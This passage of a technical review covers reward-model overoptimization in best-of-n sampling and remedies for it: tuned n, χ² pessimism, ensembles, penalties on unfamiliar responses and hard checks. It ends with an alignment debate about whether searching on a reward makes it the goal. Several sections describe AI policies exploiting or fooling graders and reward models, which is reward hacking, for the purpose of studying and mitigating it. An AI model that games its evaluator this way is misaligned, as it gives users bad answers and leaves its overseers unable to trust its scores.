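
1. For each candidate n, estimate the improvement over a single response.
2. Subtract a margin for uncertainty that is wide enough to cover all the candidates at once.
3. Choose the n with the highest result, or n = 1 if no result is positive.

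With enough logged data, the chosen n has a probability of, say, 95% of doing at least as well as a single response, and its performance approaches that of the best candidate value of n. The guarantee applies to the average over prompts like those in the logs, so some kinds of prompt may still get worse answers.

One test of the rule used GSM8K, with 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 problems. One of the reward models was OASST, an open model. As n, the number of responses it chose from, increased, its scores kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, a fixed n of 256 often did worse than a single response. The rule with the margin made fewer harmful choices than picking the n with the highest estimate. When the score is sound but the logs are short, the rule will choose too small an n. The weight formula applies only to best-of-n. A developer evaluating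 a trained policy needs the response probabilities instead, which whoever trained the policy usually has.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a criterion that uses the reward model's scores, without true rewards, to estimate the risk that the highest-scoring responses are incorrect. It models best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose correct responses score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, and both are equally common. A response that scores 2 is then about twice as likely to be correct as incorrect, but one that scores 5 is nearly eight times as likely to be incorrect as correct. The theory concerns very large n, and recognizing this risk at practical values of n remains an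 open problem.

### Coverage and pessimism

A tuned n limits how far selection can go, but it doesn't distinguish between trustworthy and untrustworthy scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method could do with an imperfect reward model. They compare the returned response with those of some better target policy and call the shortfall in average true reward the regret. Two quantities limit it, for a given prompt:

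error² = average of [ r(x, y) − r_true(x, y) ]² over responses from the original policy

coverage = average of π_target(y|x) / π_original(y|x) over responses from the target policy

A high value of the coverage coefficient is bad, because it means that the original policy rarely gives the responses the target policy favors. If the target gives only the best 1% of the original policy's responses, in their original proportions, the coefficient is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case

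regret ≥ ¼ × √( coverage × error² )

for every selection method, however many samples it draws. With a coefficient of 100 and a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret is at least 0.125.

Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. It makes no response more than n times as probable as it was before selection, so the mean squared error among the responses it returns can be up to n times the original. With a typical error of 0.05, scores can be too high by 0.2 on average at n = 16 and by 0.4 at n = 64. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with an ideal n is optimal if the target policy makes no response more than a fixed number of times as probable as the original model does. If only the average ratio between the two probabilities is limited, best-of-n can be suboptimal at every n. In either case, it can perform very badly when n is too large.

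Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the usual KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. The resulting distribution is

π_selected(y|x) = π_original(y|x) × max{ 0, ( r(x, y) − λ ) / β }

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm samples n responses, estimates λ from their scores, and accepts a response with a probability proportional to the last factor. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its score above the threshold, not exponentially as in KL-penalized training. More samples make the approximation better without making the selection more extreme, so a large n does no harm.

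In the earlier example with a bad response that scores +10, the pessimistic rule with β = 0.2 returns the bad response 4.5% of the time. Its average quality is about 0.9, compared with at most about 0.2 for full training with a KL penalty and 1.3 for best-of-n.

Experiments show a similar trade-off. On GSM8K with OASST, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of the pessimistic sampler leveled off. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) observes that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly beat the pessimistic sampler in those experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. Pessimism is thus most useful to a developer who can't tune n, although β also needs a sensible value. The same penalty also works in training, where χPO applies it. If the score is sound, the penalty lowers quality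 somewhat because it spreads probability over responses that are good but not the best.

### Average reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block also dispute the theoretical case against best-of-n. They argue that for most open-ended tasks, we can observe only which of two responses people prefer, not a numerical true reward. They therefore measure success by the win rate, or how often the returned response beats one from the original policy. They measure the reward model's error as the share of response pairs it orders wrongly, which is 1 minus its accuracy. This measure, like best-of-n but unlike the squared error, depends only on the order of the scores.

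Up to a constant factor, they prove that

shortfall in win rate ≤ n × error × log(1/error) + mismatch

where the mismatch is the part of the target policy's probability that lies beyond about n times the original policy's. Raising n reduces the mismatch but increases the first term. No method can do better than best-of-n with the ideal n, apart from the constant and the logarithm.

| | Average-reward analysis | Win-rate analysis |
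|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | How often the response beats one from the original policy |
| Error of the reward model | Mean squared difference from the true reward | Share of pairs ordered wrongly |
| Distance of the target policy | Average probability ratio | Probability beyond a chosen multiple of the original |
| Best-of-n with the ideal n | Can fall short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
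| Best-of-n with too large an n | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Both results are correct, and they agree when the true reward is either right or wrong, as in mathematics. They differ when a few responses have extreme rewards. Suppose selection makes answers slightly better 95% of the time and dangerously wrong 5% of the time. The win rate is 95%, but the average reward may be very low. The proof that best-of-n is suboptimal uses rare responses of this kind, whose rewards greatly change the average but barely change the win rate. The win-rate result is therefore reassuring for a writing assistant, but it gives little assurance against rare, serious harm.

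It also doesn't protect against a carelessly chosen n. For the reward model described earlier that ranked the worst 1% of responses highest, the first term of the bound already exceeds 1 at n = 64, so the bound provides no guarantee.

Sriraman and Block propose drawing n responses and returning one at random from the top n/M, where M is fixed. With n = 640 and M = 16, the system picks at random from the top 40. The bound contains M × error instead of n × error, so extra samples do no harm. If one response in 1,000 is bad but outscores everything else, best-of-640 returns a bad response 47% of the time. Picking at random from the top 40 returns one 1.6% of the time, the same as best-of-16.

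But the random pick isn't much better than best-of-16, despite using 40 times as many samples. If the score is perfect, the random pick's win rate against the original policy is about 97%, compared with 94% for best-of-16 and 99.8% for best-of-640. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the main method unless a developer needs performance that never falls as n grows. They prove that the χ² method can have a much larger shortfall in win rate than theirs. They did not test the counterpart in training, which would give the same reward to every response above a high quantile so that pushing scores higher gains nothing.

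### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The χ² penalty and the random pick treat all responses with the same score alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. They adapt a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for visiting states where a prediction model makes large errors. Here a large prediction error counts against a response:

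cautious score = r(x, y) − λ × ‖ predicted features − actual features ‖²

The features are the values in one of the reward model's internal layers. A small network learns to predict these values by training on ordinary responses. Its predictions should be accurate for similar responses and inaccurate for unusual ones, where the reward model's score is also less reliable.

Ideally, the method would measure distance from the reward model's own training data. Yu and colleagues instead trained the predictor on responses that the policy, Llama 3.2 3B, gave to GSM8K training problems. They selected among n responses, with n up to 512, using OASST alone, the penalty alone, or both. The table shows each method's best accuracy at any n and its accuracy at n = 512.

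| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model's curve falls by almost 8 points from its peak, while the combined score falls by only 1.5. The paper describes the combined curve as rising throughout, but its results table shows this small decline. The penalty also helped on the other two problem sets, which the predictor was not trained on, and one of them, BIG-Bench Hard, is not primarily a mathematics test.

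The penalty alone beat the reward model on all three sets, which makes the result harder to interpret. OASST was evidently inaccurate on these problems, so almost any method that favored typical answers might have helped. One of the paper's examples also suggests that the penalty partly detects formatting. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the cautious score moved it to 996th, probably because the solution lacked the required final line, which a simple program could have checked for.

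Selection worked better when the predictor had to match the reward model's features than when it had to match those of a randomly initialized network. With the random network, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with up to 81.0% in the same tests. Larger predictors matched the features more closely but led to worse selections, because they also predicted the features of strange responses well.

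Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over best-of-n only in a simplified setting with linear rewards. They did not test the penalty in reinforcement learning, where it would discourage unfamiliar responses much as a KL penalty does, and where the predictor might need retraining as the policy changed. When a training reward model is reused, the policy may already have learned to exploit its score. If the predictor is trained on that policy's responses, the exploits will look familiar. Training it on responses from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning should avoid this.

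Computing the penalty for a response takes about as much extra computation as scoring the response. The larger drawback, if the reward model is sound, is that the penalty also counts against correct but unusual answers. When most of the policy's attempts at a problem fail in the same way, the right answer may be the unusual one.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another way to find doubtful scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

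- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance

Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0, and response B scores of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 2. B has the higher mean, at 2.2 against 2.0, because one reward model greatly overrates it. A has the higher minimum, at 1.9 against 1. A also comes out ahead when half the variance is subtracted from the mean, at 2.0 against 0.3.

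The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some runs, 25% of the training labels flipped. Neither of the two conservative rules led to overoptimization in best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules achieved a higher true reward than a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

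Ensembles also helped in PPO training, but the conservative rules only reduced overoptimization there. Eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues provide one of the few direct tests of the same remedy in both selection and training, and it worked more completely in selection.

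Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained language models with five seeds each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models with different pretraining chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining gave too high a score to the responses the others chose, so an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining worked better than one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, in reranking and in reinforcement learning.

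The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set the zero point of the scores, so a score of 1 from one model may mean the same as a score of 5 from another. This makes the lowest score across models meaningless. To fix this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that keeps the scores of each pair centered near zero.

Even the better ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. Policies optimized for factual summaries wrote ones that were too short, those optimized for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The studies differ partly because Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random. Different reward models may respond differently to random noise, but people's shared preferences for a certain style are in the data that every member learns from.

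*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, optimizing it converges to optimizing the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, or a biased reward if they share a bias. When a single reward model is already sound, an ensemble of five mainly wastes computation because it requires five times as much scoring. The conservative rules may also reject a good response because one member underrates it.

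### Calibrated mixtures

An ensemble that gives every member equal weight lets weak members dilute strong ones. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, a paper from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, learn the weights from examples with known true rewards. The combined score is

combined score = ω₁ × log π₁(y|x) + ω₂ × s₂(x, y) + … + ωₘ × sₘ(x, y)

The first term is the log probability that the generating model assigns to a response, and each further score comes from a reward model or another language model. The system samples n responses and chooses among them as soft best-of-n does, after correcting for having drawn them from the generating model. To calibrate the weights, the developer samples responses to a small set of prompts, looks up their true rewards, and uses gradient ascent to raise the expected true reward. After calibration, the system can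 select responses without looking up any more true rewards.

Calibration can give a reward model a negative weight. In one test, a vision-language model with 63.4% accuracy on its own answered multiple-choice science questions, and the researchers controlled how often an artificial reward model favored the right answer. When that rate was below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, the reward model's preference for an answer was evidence against that answer, and calibration gave the reward model a negative weight. A version that, like HedgeTune, allowed only nonnegative weights on the reward could do no better than ignore it.

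For GSM8K, Wang and colleagues combined the log probabilities of four small language models, with no separate reward model. They used 200 problems for calibration and 1,119 for testing. The calibrated mixture generally improved more steadily as n grew than any single model's score or the unweighted sum of the scores. When Gemma 3 1B wrote the solutions, calibration gave by far the largest weight to Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four. But the accuracy of the selected Gemma solutions stayed below the 81.5% that Phi-3.5 achieves with a single answer. When Phi-3.5 wrote the solutions, all the methods were within a few points of one another.

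Calibration preserves more of a sound score's influence than a fixed penalty does, because it can give that score a large weight. It requires labeled examples and enough computation to run every model on every response. The mixture could in principle also serve as a training reward, but its weights are fitted to the policy that produced the calibration responses, so a developer would probably have to recalibrate as training changed that policy. A negative weight would be especially risky, since it could reward responses merely for being bad in a new way.

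### Hard checks before soft scores

If a program can check part of what makes a response acceptable, the system can discard failures before any learned score counts. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, test this on code, robot plans and questions about documents. For code, a program must parse, import its libraries and run on one example. A robot plan must be physically reachable, and an answer must cite documents that exist. The procedure is:

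1. Generate 8 or 12 candidates.
2. Remove every candidate that fails any of the three hard checks for that kind of task.
3. Convert the softer measurements, such as the share of tests passed or a judge's rating, to values between 0 and 1.
4. Return the survivor with the highest weighted sum of their logarithms, or no answer if there are no survivors.

Because of the logarithm, a value near zero on any one measurement greatly lowers the whole score. Another language model chooses the measurements and weights after reading the task but before seeing the candidates.

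The table shows the smallest and largest change for any generating model, compared with returning the first sample.

| Task | Measure | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure programming | Correct and secure | +1.3 points | +12.0 points |
| Robot plans | Successful and safe | −7 points | +7 points |
| Competitive programming | Hidden tests passed | +17.5 points | +20.7 points |
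| Questions about documents | Correct and supported | −2.2 points | +21 points |

Gains were generally largest where the first sample was often bad. There were only 15 robot scenes, so a 7-point difference is a single scene. Equal weights did about as well as the elaborate weighting on every task. Ramesh and Huang explain that the surviving candidates' soft scores were too similar for the weights to change which one was chosen.

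They credit the gains to combining hard checks with a comparison of candidates. More precisely, evidence from running or checking something helped, whether or not it was used to rule out candidates. In competitive programming, picking the program that passed the most available tests beat the full method for both models, 67.6% to 65.6% and 60.1% to 58.7%. Adding a judge's opinion of code quality to the test results made the choice slightly worse.

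Hard checks do little harm when the learned score is sound, provided they rarely reject acceptable responses. They can leave the system without an answer, which happened on 16% of the secure programming tasks for one model. Giving that model the list of failures and letting it revise once cut this to 4% and raised the success rate from 75% to 85%.

Combined checks also help in training, as they did in the rewards for SWE-RM and Qwen2.5-Math. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company's own language model, uses a program to check whether a response follows instructions and adds a penalty if the reward model scores the response below a threshold. The threshold that worked best was the average score of eight responses to the same prompt from a much larger model. Because the program checks compliance, the reward model only has to catch compliant responses of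 poor quality.

Many answers can only be partly checked, and some checks take a lot of resources. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) considers a system that can look up one claim or inspect one detail at a time, using some resources for each check. The system chooses the next check based on how likely the result is to change which response it selects. If all the leading candidates give the same date for an event, checking that date can't help the system choose between them, even though it might show that all of them are wrong.

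## Whether searching on a reward makes it the goal

The remedies above treat the reward model's errors as a matter of degree. A separate argument holds that the way the score is used also matters, because a score that was only a teaching tool during training becomes a literal goal once a system searches for high values of it. Older work on planning agents gives part of this argument a precise form, and the rest comes from a dispute among AI safety researchers about what reinforcement learning does to a policy.

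### Choosing a reward for a particular planner

A planning agent predicts where its actions will lead and picks the action with the best predicted result. Usually it plans with the same reward function that expresses what its designer wants. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, let the two differ. They define the optimal reward problem as finding

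R* = argmax_R E[ U_O(h) | G(R), M ]

where G(R) is the agent planning with reward R, M is its environment, h is the resulting history of states and actions, and U_O(h) is the total of the designer's own reward over that history. The best reward is whichever one makes this particular agent earn the most for the designer. An agent with unlimited computation could simply plan with the designer's reward. A limited agent makes systematic mistakes, and a different reward can compensate for them.

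The older, standard way to help a planner that looks only a few steps ahead is to add an estimate of future reward at the last state it reaches, as chess programs do. Sorg and colleagues prove that a change to the reward can reproduce the effect of any such "leaf value", but some reward changes have no equivalent leaf value. Suppose two routes start and end in the same places and one runs along the edge of a pit. A reward can penalize the route along the pit, but a leaf value adjusts both routes equally because it depends only on the final state.

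Whether this extra freedom helps depends on the planner's approximations.

| Planner | How it works | Sources of error | Can a tuned reward beat the best leaf values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full finite-horizon planning | Averages exactly over every branch to a fixed depth | Ignores everything beyond that depth | No |
| Sparse Sampling | Samples a few outcomes of each action | Also has noisy estimates and an upward bias | Yes |
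| UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search | Samples a limited number of trajectories | Also averages in the poor moves of early trajectories | Yes |

They tested the last two planners on random 5-by-5 mazes with eight pits. The designer's reward was 1 for reaching the goal, and falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. In the Sparse Sampling test, 20% of moves slipped sideways and the planner sampled only two outcomes per action. At each search depth, agents with tuned rewards did better than agents with leaf values. With exactly correct leaf values, an agent that looked one step ahead beat one that looked three steps ahead, because the deeper tree introduced more sampling error.

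The UCT agents ran in mazes without slipping and sampled 100 trajectories. Tuned rewards brought them close to the best possible performance at every depth tested, up to 15 steps. Leaf values helped less as the depth grew. At a depth of five, leaf values tuned for the planner beat the true ones, so the most accurate estimate of future reward was not the best one to search with.

The upward bias in Sparse Sampling is the optimizer's curse inside a search tree. At each level the planner takes the maximum of several noisy estimates and passes it up, so the errors compound. Suppose branch X leads to ten options, all worth 0, and branch Y leads to one option worth 1. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate under X averages 1.54, and the planner tends to choose X. A penalty of 1 for entering X lowers that average to 0.54, so the planner tends to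 choose Y.

A planner with exact estimates doesn't need the penalty, and the penalty can make its choices worse. If the options under X were really worth 1.5, the exact planner would value X at 0.5 after the penalty and wrongly choose Y. The noisy planner would value X at about 2.04 and choose correctly. Which reward is better therefore depends on the planner, even when the environment and the designer are the same.

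The formula implies that a reward fitted to one optimizer need not suit another, although Sorg and colleagues did not move a tuned reward between planners, and their mazes are far simpler than language. Language models provide similar cases. The inaccurate reward model that Razin and colleagues built trains a policy quickly but would be terrible at choosing among outputs. *InfAlign* transforms the reward to solve a similar problem, in which the deployed system will run best-of-4. A developer who has adjusted a reward model until PPO produces good policies has at best found a good reward for PPO, and it may not be good for choosing among outputs.

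Their method for tuning the reward also uses one reward as the training signal and another to guide the search. The agent acts, collects the designer's reward, and uses a policy gradient to adjust the reward it plans with. Each learning run began with the agent searching directly on the designer's reward, and the agent ended up doing better with the tuned rewards.

### Reward as a training signal

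Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal. In policy gradient methods, the reward only scales the update to the weights. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not represent the reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The resulting training updates strengthen its tendencies to recognize trash, pick it up and drop it in the bin. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it has no particular reason to press the button itself, because training has not strengthened any tendency to seek button presses. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the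 task without getting the reward.

One objection is that training selects for policies that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for everything that went along with reward in training. If the robot got a reward exactly when trash reached the bin, selection can't distinguish a policy that pursues reward from one that pursues clean floors. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but few people make that their aim.

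Several researchers disputed this in the comments. Paul Christiano argued that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to favor policies that choose actions this way. Steve Byrnes defended a weaker claim, that the agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward, because an agent that comes to value the task early on may avoid the experiences that would teach it to value reward instead. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if reward and task completion almost always coincide, but less so if they constantly differ a little. With human feedback, for example, a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

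Finnveden's condition describes learned reward models well, since their scores always differ somewhat from quality. The experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues show that policies learn to exploit a weak grader, but they don't show that the policy represents the grader or reasons about it. If answers that meet half of a criterion keep earning credit, the gradient will make such answers more common even in a policy with no concept of being graded.

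Turner has since conceded part of the point. By 2025 he thought his original reply had overlooked pretraining. Pretraining includes a lot of text about rewards and graders, so a language model may already produce thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can then strengthen. He considers the matter an empirical question.

### Turner's exception for search, and Gwern's objection

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO. Model-free algorithms learn which actions to take without using a model of the environment to plan ahead. The original essay had already made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Turner later stated the exception more generally, saying that a system does optimize the reward if most of its optimization comes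 from explicit search on an explicit reward.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objects that the essay covers a class of algorithms that matters little, and that it has led many readers to the wrong conclusion. A planner can respond to a new reward without first experiencing every state, so Gwern expects planning agents to outperform agents that repeat what has worked. Gwern also expects this to apply to language models trained with a model-free algorithm, because they have learned to imitate text by people who plan, and a capable one may therefore plan for reward too.

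Gwern and Turner disagree about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. It combines a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a Monte Carlo tree search. Gwern argues that the program plans over a simulated game whose reward is winning, so winning is its target, whatever outer process adjusted its parameters. Turner says the system as a whole does not optimize reward. He thinks the important factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search at run time.

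Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reward. Except near the end of a game, AlphaZero's search rarely reaches a final position, so it mostly compares the network's predictions of who will win. The search therefore looks for a high estimate of reward, and that estimate can be wrong. Researchers have built opponents that defeat KataGo, a strong Go program with a similar design, by steering it into positions it misjudges.

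The tree search with a value model in Liu and colleagues' experiments resembles AlphaZero in this respect. Best-of-n is simpler because it ranks finished responses directly by the reward model's score, with no prediction in between. The selection step uses that score as its criterion, whatever the policy has learned to pursue.

A commenter on Turner's essay usefully suggested distinguishing the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. A system that selects among outputs has a third target, that of its selection rule. PPO may have raised the average score, and the policy may contain nothing that looks for a high score, but the deployed system still returns the highest-scoring response. Asking whether "the AI" optimizes reward conflates these three targets.

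### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, describes the same difference as one between direct and amortized optimization. In the notation used here,

direct: y = argmax_y r(x, y), computed afresh for each prompt x

amortized: y = f(x), where training has already fitted f to good answers for many prompts

A chess program that is given only the rules and searches the tree of moves is a direct optimizer, while a network trained on millions of games to pick a good move without searching is an amortized one. "Amortized" refers to spreading the large amount of computation used in training over many later uses, each of which needs little.

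With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the highest-scoring answer, however strange it is. An amortized optimizer instead gets better at predicting what a good answer looks like, based on its training data. Millidge therefore expects amortized systems to stay closer to their past behavior, with most of the risk coming from poor generalization. A direct optimizer can depart from its past behavior as far as its computation allows.

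Commenters raised two objections. First, a network that answers in one pass may have learned to do some search internally, so an amortized method can produce a direct optimizer. Second, more computation in reinforcement learning usually means more experience. If exploration is wide enough to find the strange high-scoring answers, the policy will learn to produce them, and removing them from the data may be as hard as keeping a direct optimizer away from them.

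Most strong systems combine amortized and direct optimization, and best-of-n is a simple example. The trained policy generates candidate outputs (the amortized part), and the system picks the one the reward model scores highest (the direct part).

This lets us estimate how much of the optimization comes from search, which Turner's exception depends on. For a 200-token response from a vocabulary of 50,000, a policy whose uncertainty averages 1 nat per token is about 1,960 nats away from choosing tokens uniformly at random. Best-of-64 adds at most 3.2 nats, so by this measure search contributes less than 0.2% of the total.

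But nearly all of those 1,960 nats go into producing fluent, relevant text, which has nothing to do with the reward model. Measured from the policy before reward training, OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs typically reached about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall, so best-of-64, at 3.2 nats, would add roughly a third as much again. If the policy has never been trained against the reward model, all the optimization of that score comes from search. "Most of the optimization" is therefore too loose a test to settle whether a best-of-n system optimizes reward. It also doesn't measure harm, since 3.2 nats of selection can be enough for a rare flaw to reach many users.

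### Turner's case against optimizing a grader's output

In two further essays from 2022, Turner argued against a design for advanced AI in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's whole purpose is to find plans that the grader rates highly. He calls this grader optimization. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor looks for a high estimate, which it could get from a plan that produces many diamonds or from one that misleads the grader.

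He illustrates it with two imaginary children, one who values working hard and behaving well, and another who values doing whatever his mother would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. As the second child comes to understand his mother better, he finds that irrelevant things affect her ratings. For example, she likes the gym teacher, so she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the gym teacher. If the child became vastly more intelligent, he might find some meaningless sequence of scribbles that makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first child might also make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for such plans.

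Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He also objected that the design is wasteful, because the designer builds one component that tries to fool the grader and then has to strengthen the grader against it.

Turner explicitly exempts the use of a grader in training from his argument. Someone who watches an agent and rewards it for touching a diamond is using evaluations to shape the agent, but the resulting agent need not care about evaluations. Turner also doesn't object to every decision that involves a rating. A person who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimizer, though he would become one if his only aim in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

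A reward model used only to train a policy falls under the exemption, but one that selects outputs falls somewhere between the five plans and the imaginary child. The selection step's only purpose is a high score, which fits Turner's description of the actor. But it only chooses among candidates the policy has written, and an ordinary policy writes them to answer the prompt, so no part of the system is trying to fool the grader.

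The number of candidates matters too. Turner accepts that the optimizer's curse comes in degrees. Someone choosing among three research projects may pass over the most promising one because of a bad mood, but has little reason to fear a fatal mistake. If one response in a billion would fool the reward model completely and outscore everything else, a search over more candidates is more likely to find and select it.

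| Method | How often a user receives the fooling response |
|---|---|
| One sample | 1 in 1 billion |
| Best-of-64 | About 1 in 16 million |
| Best-of-1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| Best of four candidates at each of ten steps | At most about 1 in 1,000 |
| Exhaustive search over all responses | Always |

The fourth row is an upper limit, which the system reaches only if every partial score leads towards the bad response. All five methods can use the same reward model, and the last four choose by its score, so a yes-or-no answer to whether the score is the goal leaves out most of what a developer needs to know. Turner's warning applies fully to exhaustive search and to methods that deliberately construct high-scoring text, but much less to a choice among 64 ordinary answers.

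Turner also considered an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of plans, much as Sriraman and Block's method does with responses. He objected that somebody must choose the distribution of plans. If every possible plan is equally likely, there may be no fraction at which most of the chosen plans are good. In best-of-n, the policy supplies the distribution. This answers the objection if most of the policy's high-scoring responses are good, which the developer can check by reading a sample of them.

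### The source of the short list

The most direct challenge to this reassurance came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on Turner's essays. He agreed that realistic agents generate two or three plans and choose among them, instead of searching over every possible plan. He didn't think this alone makes them safe, because some process has already selected the plans before the grader scores them, and the developer has to ask what that process favors. A short list may be safe because its plans resemble ones that have worked before, or because the process that wrote them has good values. It may also be safe because nothing has selected the plans strongly, but then the system probably isn't very capable.

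Shah replied more broadly that Turner had compared the dangers of one approach with the hopes for another. An agent that optimizes a grader may trick it, but one that acts on values learned in training may have learned slightly wrong values, for example because its trainer once rewarded a picture of diamonds by mistake. Shah also thought a grader could be good enough without being perfect, provided the actor can't find its remaining errors.

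The two discussed how long a grader has to stay reliable. If a developer uses it only in training, it has to judge the training outputs well, and the finished agent then acts without it. If the grader chooses plans at deployment, it must withstand every plan the agent ever proposes. Shah answered that an agent without a grader can also go wrong as it meets new situations or becomes more capable. The difference still matters to a developer deciding whether to reuse a reward model, because reuse extends the period over which the score has to be right and adds prompts that nobody examined during training.

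Shah suggested several ways to make a planner with an evaluator safer, and some of them apply to best-of-n. The evaluator should have information about how the planner arrived at a plan, since the finished plan may not show its purpose. A reward model that reads only the final answer lacks this information. The planner should stay close to the kinds of plan on which the evaluator has a track record. A small n and the penalty on unfamiliar responses both aim at this. If the planner becomes more capable, the evaluator should too, which doesn't happen when a developer switches to a stronger policy but keeps the old reward model.

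Wei Dai, another commenter, argued that considering more plans raises the chance of finding an unusually good one, but also of finding a bad one that looks good. A sensible planner therefore limits how many plans it considers and tries to improve its evaluations so that it can safely consider more. Turner did not regard this as grader optimization, because such a planner does not want to find and carry out the highest-rated of all possible plans. A developer tuning n with HedgeTune or logged data would act much like this planner. Unlike the selection rule, the developer treats the score as evidence and can decide to rely on it less.

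Other replies questioned whether avoiding search is necessary or possible, because planning is too useful for developers to give up and somebody will have to find a way to get its benefits safely. Turner answered that he has no objection to planning as such. Another commenter pointed out that Go programs can search on their reward without harm because the rules of the game define it exactly. The same is true of a search scored by a proof checker. If the score and the true reward are identical, it makes no difference that the score has become the goal.

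Shah's question about where the candidates come from matters most for reusing a learned reward model. The billion-to-one example assumed a policy that writes fooling responses only by accident. A policy trained on the same score may write them regularly because training has rewarded them, whether or not the policy represents the grader. Turner's exemption for graders used in training doesn't cover this case, because here training has supplied the search with the candidates most likely to fool the reward model.
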